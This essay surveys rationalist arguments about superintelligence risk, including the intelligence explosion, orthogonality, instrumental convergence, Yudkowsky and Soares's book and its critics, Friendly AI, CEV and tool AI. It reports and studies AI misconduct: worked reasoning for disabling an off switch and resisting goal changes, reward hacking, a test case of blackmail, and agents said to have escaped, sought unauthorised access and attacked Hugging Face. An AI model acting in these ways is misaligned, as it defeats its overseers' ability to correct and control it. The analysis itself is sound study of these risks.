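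The humanitarian passages fit a different reading, in which superintelligence is the one means to every other end, and those concerns clearly moved him. There is less evidence that he was concerned for AIs as moral patients. He supposed that a benevolent superintelligence would respect all sentient minds, whatever their form, but he did not argue for building AIs so that they could enjoy being alive. Goal displacement hardly applies, because the institute was less than a year old when he revised the *Principles*.

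In a few passages, Yudkowsky went beyond treating superintelligence as a provisional end. In the *Principles*, he imagined that we knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, and thought that people everywhere might still adopt it as a common aim. "Dying in the creation of something better" struck him as less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He went further in the 1998 post, asking whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater and so gave meaning to all its dead ancestors.

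Some of this is milder than it sounds. He was comparing extermination with other deaths, which he thought were certain in the long run, and he said that he would much prefer a future in which people lived. He also said that his dedication hardly changed as the odds of these outcomes moved between 0 and 90 per cent, but this does not prove that he loved the machine for its own sake. Anyone who accepted the bet would say the same, because any remaining chance of finding the Meaning is enough to justify it. The phrases "something better" and "something greater" are hard to explain by the bet, because he does not make them depend on the superintelligence having found out what is right. He apparently values the superintelligence for its own sake, since he treats its existence as enough to make the deaths worthwhile.

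Yudkowsky dropped the original plan when he stopped believing that a superintelligence would discover morality unaided, though he still wanted to build a different kind of superintelligence. Someone who held the goal provisionally should have done the same. But whether he held it provisionally would have made little difference to anyone living alongside the machine he first proposed, because under the Interim Meaning the superintelligence was to judge whether human beings were worth keeping, and he had agreed in advance to accept the verdict.

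## Why rationalists expect superintelligence to be powerful and indifferent to people

By about 2003 Yudkowsky had stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. He replaced that belief with an argument that is now the standard rationalist case for fearing AI. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could become far more capable than people, perhaps very quickly. A mind's intelligence does not determine its goals, but power is useful for achieving nearly any goal. Current training methods do not reliably give AI the goals its developers intend. A superintelligence made by these methods would therefore probably want something other than human welfare, have the power to get it, and kill everyone in the process.

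Most critics accept some of these claims and reject others. The evidence also differs from claim to claim. Whether intelligence can be combined with any goal is a philosophical question, while economists have begun to measure how fast AI improves AI.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or progress may be limited by something intelligence alone can't supply, such as computer chips.

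In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the gains shrink as the easy improvements run out. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans build rockets. He inferred that returns to better brains had not fallen off sharply over that range. Natural selection didn't become a better design process as it produced those brains, whereas an AI improving its own design would also become a better designer. His inference about brains is shaky, because much of the human advantage comes from language and writing, which let people build on what earlier generations learned.

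A toy equation shows how much depends on the answer. Let I stand for an AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = I^k

where k measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. The equation is only an illustration. Nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, k would not stay constant, and nothing real becomes infinite.

| k | I at time 1 | Time to go from 1 to 10 | Time to go from 10 to 100 |
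|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | Infinite | 0.9 | 0.09 |

When k is below 1, each tenfold gain takes longer than the one before. When k is 1, growth is exponential and every tenfold gain takes the same time. When k is above 1, each tenfold gain takes less time than the one before, and I becomes infinite at time 1/(k − 1), which is 1 for k = 2 and 10 for k = 1.1. A small change in the strength of the feedback can therefore turn a slow process into an explosion.

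Superintelligence does not require an intelligence explosion. With k at 0.5, the AI still reaches 36 times its starting level by time 10. If that is enough to overpower humanity, the slower growth only gives people more time to prepare. Speed matters mainly because it determines how long people can study an AI at one level before they have to deal with the next.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson expected rapid change. He had estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and that another jump of the same kind would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might go from insignificance to overwhelming power before anyone else could catch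 up. Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms that traded with and copied one another, as it had in the past. He argued that most useful innovations are small and that few stay secret.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Engelbart's group invented much of modern computing without ever getting far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the process. Human brains still did most of the thinking, and the tools did not improve them.

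Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions such as "recursion" and "optimization power" that nobody had tested, whereas economists had tested their growth models against past data. That was a fair criticism in 2008. Events so far have also favoured Hanson on whether a lone project would pull far ahead, since several companies now release systems of roughly similar ability. But having many competing AIs protects people only if some of those AIs care about them, and companies that train their systems in similar ways may all make the same mistakes.

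### Is AI research feeding on itself?

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, have done much of the work that Hanson found missing. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1, which corresponds to k above 1 in the toy equation.

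The first quantity is how much research effort improves algorithms. They put it at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much improvements in algorithms raise an AI's capabilities. They put this at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The third is how much a one-point gain on that index adds to research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence. To meet the condition, the product of the three must exceed 1, so each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

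Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Anthropic raised the score of its AI system, Claude, by 16 points between a version of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, x is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become about twelve times as productive. The economists think even the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

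This is evidence that no explosion was under way during that period, but weak evidence about the next few years. The estimate is an average, and its authors believe the return is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Their paper also considers an acceleration confined to tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. An AI could then get much better at AI research without getting much better at persuading people or running a factory, skills it would presumably need to take over the world.

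Higher AI revenue also pays for more chips, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years after AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, which sceptics doubt will happen soon.

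The newest measurements come from inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR examined the company's data from mid-August to late October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and published a different view in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It believes that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months.

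The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

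Even a confirmed doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because a better tool can double a laboratory's pace once without leading to further gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Progress can be rapid while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, and the feedback can become self-sustaining before anyone sees an acceleration. METR's finding makes it more plausible that AI can speed up its own development, but the strength of the feedback relative to the growing difficulty of research is still unknown.

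The risk from current models is a separate matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the chance that people lose control of AI.

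### Intelligence without good intentions

Rationalists find this alarming because they don't expect greater intelligence to make a mind kinder. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The best-known illustration is his 2003 paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would turn the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, then do the same to whatever else it could reach. It would not be hostile to people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies to make paperclips.

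The main argument for the thesis starts from the difference between knowing how to bring something about and wanting it. Which action would produce the most paperclips is a question of fact. A machine could be very good at answering it without caring about the answer, just as a general can know the best way to attack a city without wanting to. If an engineer then connects the machine to a program that carries out whichever action it names, the result is a paperclip maximiser. Making the machine more intelligent improves its answers, but the question is still about paperclips. The word "almost" allows for a few odd cases, such as a mind that wants above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

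Moral realists can accept the orthogonality thesis, but the philosopher Nick Land rejects it because he thinks intelligence has a purpose of its own.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, without any estimate of how likely it is. A clever machine could want only paperclips, but we can't infer from this what engineers will get when they train a machine on human writing and reward it for being helpful. The thesis therefore doesn't prove that AI will be indifferent to people. Polite chatbots don't refute it either, since it also allows for kind superintelligences.

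### Why most goals make power useful

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a paperclip maximiser would seek metal, energy and computers and try to avoid being switched off, and so would a machine whose goal was to prove theorems or cure cancer. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for this claim in 2008.

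A machine can have a reason to keep itself running even if it doesn't value its own survival. Suppose it will make a million paperclips if it stays on and none if its owners switch it off, and there is a one in ten chance that they will. Its expected output is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 paperclips. If it can disable the switch by making 1,000 fewer paperclips, its expected output rises to 999,000, so it disables the switch. The calculation is the same if the goal is to cure patients. Like the AI that wanted chocolate, the machine would also stop anyone from changing its goals.

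The claim has exceptions. A machine whose goal is to fetch one cup of coffee has little use for a second power station. A machine whose goal is to obey its owners, including when they tell it to stop, has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The claim also applies only to machines that plan ahead and weigh outcomes, which a calculator doesn't do. The claim implies that a capable agent with a large, open-ended goal is dangerous unless the goal includes people's welfare or their authority over the machine. The question is then whether engineers can give a machine such a goal.

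### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that engineers can't do this with present methods. Their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is the fullest popular statement of the rationalist case. It concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence.

Companies train an AI by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to billions of numbers so that the AI's output scores better. The engineers choose what to score, but they don't write the AI's goals and can't yet reliably read them off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants and produced people who love ice cream. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for would have had trouble predicting a love of ice cream, or the peacock's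 tail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Rationalists give little weight to the good behaviour of existing chatbots. Companies train chatbots to say they are friendly, so a chatbot would say this whatever was going on inside it. An AI could act kindly in training from many different motives, and these might lead to very different behaviour once it had more power. A child who shares sweets while the teacher is watching may be generous or may want praise, and the difference shows only when the teacher is out of the room.

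Engineers normally deal with this sort of ignorance by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because people can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work "on the first try" once it is. Engineers can learn from a crashed aeroplane and fix the design, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

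### Is the case unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. They point out that the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals spends more than 1,400 words on an imaginary company and almost none on experiments with real systems. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences can't be tested on anything that exists, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret every new finding to fit their theory. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute.

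The book's online appendix lists real incidents. Claude blackmailed someone in a test, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattered its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares take such cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are human failings, and that they are rare among chatbots. The human character of these failures is only mildly reassuring, because a person with ordinary selfishness and unlimited power could be a catastrophe for everyone else.

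Their objection to the comparison with evolution is better. Natural selection can act only on genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it resembles a child's learning more than the evolution of a species. They observe that someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This resemblance makes training much less likely to produce goals at random. Different motives can still look alike in training, because people brought up to condemn cheating sometimes cheat when they think nobody is looking.

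They also compare the appeal to many possible motives to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. One can imagine many sinister reasons for baking them, such as wanting to poison everyone, but no sensible person treats the number of possible reasons as a probability. Defenders of the book can reply that we trust the colleague because we have experience with millions of people, whereas we have never met a superintelligence. That lack of experience is a good reason to be unsure what a superintelligence would want, but it hardly justifies being nearly certain that it would kill us.

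The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to judge. One reader of the EA Forum copy of the essay objected that Yudkowsky had long ago warned against opponents who accept only one kind of evidence. That is a weak reply, since what gradient descent does to an AI's goals is an empirical question. A better reply is that observations can test a theory only where its predictions differ from those of its rivals. Both sides expect AIs to grow more capable and to behave fairly well for as long as people can correct them, so today's well-behaved chatbots can't settle the matter. But if present observations fit both theories, Yudkowsky and Soares have to base their confidence on theoretical arguments, and those arguments support much less than near certainty.

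The two sides also disagree about whether people will get only one try. Barnett and his co-authors deny that there is a sharp line between harmless AIs and all-powerful ones. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, during which people can find problems and fix them. They think companies have been doing this since GPT-1, releasing models, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. How much time people would have depends on the strength of the feedback. In the toy equation, going from 10 to 100 takes about 14 units of time when k is 0.5, which leaves room for many corrections, but less than a tenth of one unit when k is 2. Even a slow rise doesn't guarantee success if the AIs behave well only because people can still correct them.

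Some of this disagreement has since narrowed. Patel (2026) brought Erdil together with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They agreed that either probability was high enough to justify serious planning. They still disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much evidence the pleasantness of present AIs provides on that question.

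### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May and had soon reached the internet. It adds that the public learned only in August that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

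Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. This is better evidence of instrumental convergence than any thought experiment. Nobody had told the agents to organise, and a high score is about as modest a goal as an AI could have, yet they sought resources and access that nobody had given them. The incident also fits the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, since OpenAI presumably wanted agents that would do the task and stay in the environment where it had put them.

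But the agents were being tested on hacking. They broke into the wrong computers, which is less surprising than if OpenAI had given them a task that didn't involve breaking into any. The incident does not clearly favour Yudkowsky and Soares over their critics, because Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had named "reward hacking", in which an AI gets a high score by means its designers didn't intend, among the most plausible future risks. It is harder to square with the critics' confidence in trial and error, which works only if people notice an AI's mistakes in time. If agents had indeed been breaking loose since May, OpenAI had about two months to correct the problem before the July attack, and did not.

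Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, takes the incident very seriously. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training produces models that want high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempt to seize power would. But the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The two sides disagree about whether more capable agents would have that ambition, and this attack can't settle the question because the agents involved lacked it.

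Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is a terrible risk, but far from the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evidence from 2026 fits his estimate better than theirs. It makes rapid progress and unauthorised conduct by AI more credible than they were in 2008, but it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would care about people at all.

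### Having ends and being one

Rationalists fear the superintelligence in this argument because it has ends of its own, but they do not think that having ends makes it valuable. A paperclip maximiser, for example, values paperclips for their own sake, and few people think its existence would make the universe better.

By both tests, Yudkowsky and Soares clearly do not value AI for its own sake. They do not want a superintelligence that benefits nobody, since they want nobody to build one by present methods. They would also accept another route to the benefits. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu note that the two suggest they favour making people more intelligent.

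Yudkowsky's views changed most on this point. In 2000 he could imagine a superintelligence that exterminated humanity and still call it "something better", because he thought greater intelligence was a large part of what made a mind better. Once he accepted that a brilliant mind could want nothing except paperclips, he could no longer conclude that a successor was worth dying for because it was more intelligent. He could still want a superintelligence with the right goals, and for many years he tried to work out how to build one.

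## Friendly AI and the attempt to make superintelligence serve human aims

By June 2001, Yudkowsky was more concerned with what a superintelligence would want than with how soon someone could build one, which had been his question in *The Plan to Singularity*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned the fallback morality he had begun to work out the year before into a nearly book-length design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. He wanted the design to keep working after the AI had far surpassed its makers, so he refused to rely on keeping the AI ignorant, feeding it false beliefs or locking it up, all of which he expected to fail in the long run.

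### Goals that an AI can doubt

Like the AI that wanted chocolate, an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. It would resist even if its programmers only wanted to delete a goal they had included by mistake.

Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that treats its goals as guesses about what it should do. He called this external reference semantics, because the guesses refer to something outside the AI and may be wrong about it. Such an AI would have no reason to defend its goals against correction, just as a physicist has no reason to defend her estimate of an electron's mass against a better measurement.

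In one of his examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If it is certain, it starts at once. If it has doubts, it first spends a few seconds asking. For example, with invented numbers, suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that it has understood, acting on a correct understanding is worth 100, acting on a mistaken one is worth −1,000,000, and asking subtracts 1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901, and asking first has one of 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98.

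Doubt about its goals helps an AI only if it correctly understands what evidence would resolve that doubt. In another version of the story, the AI decides that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction, and proposes to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied with everything. Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI treat the programmer's words as evidence of what a sane version of him intends. It would also trace its goals back to their causes and discard any that came from an error. But the programmers would still have to design the AI to interpret evidence correctly, and an AI that misread evidence would misread their corrections too.

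### What survived of the search for the Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky still sought a morality beyond the programmers' own. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If someone later wrote a *Creating Friendlier AI* with a better philosophy, the machine would recognize the improvement and redesign itself to match. He described the whole problem as how to build the best possible philosopher, which is close to what he had wanted in 1996.

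He still thought objective morality was possible, and wrote that he would take it if he could get it. But he no longer needed it, since he now thought some things could be worth wanting even without it.

Yudkowsky thought that humanity could supply a moral standard if the universe did not. He divided a person into what nearly all humans share, the abilities in which they differ by degree, and individual beliefs and personality. The AI was to base its morality on the first two and ignore the programmers' personalities. He expected that when the AI combined everyone's wishes, the selfish ones would cancel out, because each favours a different person, and the wishes for fairness would add up. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair answer is half each. Giving the first child three-quarters as a compromise would reward him for asking for more.

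### Why a list of principles is not enough

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving AI a few good rules, as many people who thought about its morality had proposed. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, he argued, and a short list leaves out nearly all of them. People who hear "protect human life" fill in the rest without noticing, because they already care about freedom, fun and privacy. A machine that lacked those concerns might keep everyone safe by letting nobody do anything. He thought most careless designs would fail more crudely. For example, an AI rewarded for making people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

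In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile as well as complex, so a future shaped by nearly all our values could still be worthless. His best example is boredom. A superintelligence that understood everything people enjoy, but not their dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

Complexity alone does not make value fragile. Suppose people value 245 things, a civilisation has 245 units of effort to spend, and x units spent on any one thing produce √x of value. Spreading the effort evenly produces 245. An AI that knows about only ten of the things spends 24.5 units on each and produces 10 × √24.5, or about 50, a fifth of what was possible. But an AI that misses only one of the 245 produces about 244.5, a negligible loss. If the values multiply instead of adding, missing even one reduces the total to zero. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends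 on how many values are like boredom, whose absence spoils the others, rather than like a fondness for gardening, and nobody has counted them.

In 2004 it was also hard to see how anyone could get so much detail into a machine. That looks easier now, since chatbots trained on human writing can usually tell that a person who asks to be rid of a disease does not want to be killed. But under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand what people value and still pursue other goals.

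### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky's alternative to a list was to have the AI work out what people would want, a proposal he called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He illustrated it with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

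Yudkowsky's proposed AI would start with the wishes of everyone now alive and give its programmers no extra weight. It would correct each person's factual mistakes, then predict what the person would want after thinking longer and better. It would also consider who the person would like to be. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the killing, so Yudkowsky excludes it from Fred's volition. The AI would also predict how people would change one another as they grew up together, because nobody forms values in isolation. It would leave out any desire that the person would not want it to count.

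Predictions of what someone would come to want may be poor, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how poor. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in a man who would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is today.

Predicted wishes cohere when many people share them, they are strong and clear, and they meet no strong opposition. A majority is not enough; in Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but one could multiply the percentage of people by a score for strength and clarity. If the minority scores 0.9 and the majority 0.1, the minority wins by 9 (10 × 0.9) to 6 (60 × 0.1).

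The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose our distant, much wiser selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

When people's wishes conflict and neither side prevails, the AI leaves the matter open until people decide. If a young AI finds the whole calculation too uncertain, it must wait, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. It may also conclude that humanity does not want anything in particular.

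Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step. Extrapolated humanity could replace it with another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Two days after writing the essay, he was revising it. He now worried that rules requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and thought a large enough consensus should be able to rewrite the whole system.

### A dam and a shrine

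In a hypothetical case, a hill people and a valley people share a river. The hill people want a dam to stop the floods, and the valley people oppose it because they think it would dry out their fields. In fact, the dam would fill with silt within ten years, and replanting the forest upstream would prevent both floods and droughts. The two peoples also quarrel over a shrine that the hill people now hold and that each side believes its god gave to it.

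| Matter | What they want now | What they would want after extrapolation | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam | Hill people for it, valley people against | Both want the forest replanted | Helps to replant the forest |
| Control of the shrine | Each people wants it | Each still wants it, about equally strongly | Does not award it to either |
| Destruction of the shrine | A few fanatics on each side would rather destroy it than lose it | Nearly everyone would be horrified | Prevents it |

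The quarrel over the dam rested on a mistake of fact, so it ends once the two peoples know more. They would still disagree about the shrine even if they knew more and hated each other less, but the AI can protect it because they agree about what must not happen to it.

Leaving the question of control open favours the hill people, who keep the shrine if the AI does nothing. The answer also depends on how far the AI extrapolates. After another century of imagined reflection, the valley people might lose their faith and stop wanting the shrine, so someone who can choose how far to extrapolate could choose the winner. Yudkowsky saw this danger and would let the AI try only a couple of variations in search of agreement. If the programmers disliked the result so much that they wanted to start again with a different method, he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes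 gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

### Objections to CEV

In the 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, a reader named Phil Goetz compared moral progress to evolution in order to criticize coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He argued that CEV would help people achieve their highest goals but could never improve those goals, because people's preferences would replace the forces that had shaped morality so far. Another reader replied that if extrapolated humanity did not want to look for a better morality, actual humanity would not look for one either.

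The 2004 essay partly answers Goetz. CEV is supposed to predict moral growth, so if our descendants would condemn some present practice as we condemn slavery, the AI finds out now. The answer is incomplete because people don't always welcome the influences that improve them. Yudkowsky observes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. CEV lets people decide what goes into their own extrapolation, and such a man might well want the AI to ignore any influence that would change his mind about it. A wiser version of him would decide differently, but to consult that version, the AI would have to extrapolate him before asking which extrapolation he accepts. Yudkowsky admits that he has not fully worked out the order of such steps.

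Choosing whose wishes count is also a moral choice, as Yudkowsky concedes when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He defends consulting all of humanity by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely want advice. Nobody could persuade them to build it on American values, but they might agree to consult everyone, and would want an American programmer to do the same. He would therefore advise them to consult everyone, and he follows that advice himself.

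That is a good argument for including one's human enemies, but a much weaker one for including anyone who is not human or not yet born. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent could then pass a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, and no voter would be worse off. People's selfish wishes might cancel out because they conflict, but a preference for human beings over other creatures would not, because people share it. Yudkowsky would not write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

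Hanson objected in 2008 that an AI built to follow a procedure still serves the wishes of whoever chose the procedure, and that many people would regard launching it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who offers to divide a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. He is right about the motives, but people can reasonably object when strangers make such a decision for them without asking, even if the result is fair.

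CEV does not guarantee that humanity survives, because it leaves that decision to what people would want, and extrapolated humanity might want something else to replace it. CEV's early rules make this difficult, since ending humanity is a drastic act that a determined minority could block. Yudkowsky then weakened that protection by letting a strong consensus rewrite the rules. He also accepted that people extrapolated far enough might become Powers whom we could not understand. He could imagine giving the world to an incomprehensible volition, but "would want there to be a comprehensible reason".

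### A superintelligence that is nobody

To carry out CEV, an AI would have to predict billions of people, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might be a person, so deleting it could kill someone. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that rough models of whole populations would be enough. An AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would come to accept some proposition, without simulating any of them in detail. He worried that a ban on sentient simulations might bias the results, including the result about which simulations count as sentient.

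In late 2008 he extended the concern to the AI itself and proposed a powerful optimiser, a system very good at bringing about chosen outcomes, that would be designed not to be a person. He said he was not ready to be a father. Giving a new kind of mind a life worth living seemed to him even harder than making an AI friendly, and he did not want to solve both problems at once. A mistake would also be harder to undo, because rewriting or erasing a program that was a person would wrong that person.

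To make this possible, he wanted a test that errs in only one direction. It may wrongly flag a thermostat as a possible person, but it must never clear an actual person. The AI's designers, and the AI when it builds models of people, would then use only what the test had cleared. They would need only a partial theory of consciousness, enough to be sure that some useful systems are not people. Nobody has found such a test, and it may clear only systems too simple to be of much use.

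Yudkowsky proposed to avoid making an AI person because he thought such a person would matter morally. If the AI is not a moral patient, people can use it entirely as a means without mistreating anyone. But if they make an AI person without noticing, it will serve humanity's wishes and have no say of its own, because CEV includes only human beings.

In a June 2004 message, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, and was not something external that an independent AI would try to satisfy.

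### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* after people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. He declined to recommend it and argued that its approach, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if the institute switched on a supposedly friendly AI, even if the argument for its friendliness seemed airtight and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

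Karnofsky suggested building tools instead of agents. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and explains it to the user, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose to build a tool. A tool would have no wishes of its own and no motive to deceive anyone. It could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

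Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into mathematics. A superhuman planner might propose a DNA sequence to cure cancer, and no human could check that it would work. If the designers reward the machine for plans that people understand and predictions that come true, it might tell a patient that he will certainly die soon, and the prediction would come true if he then killed himself. If they reward it for good outcomes instead, it may tell people falsehoods that lead to those outcomes. Someone would need to foresee such failures, which Yudkowsky thought required the same skills as designing a friendly agent.

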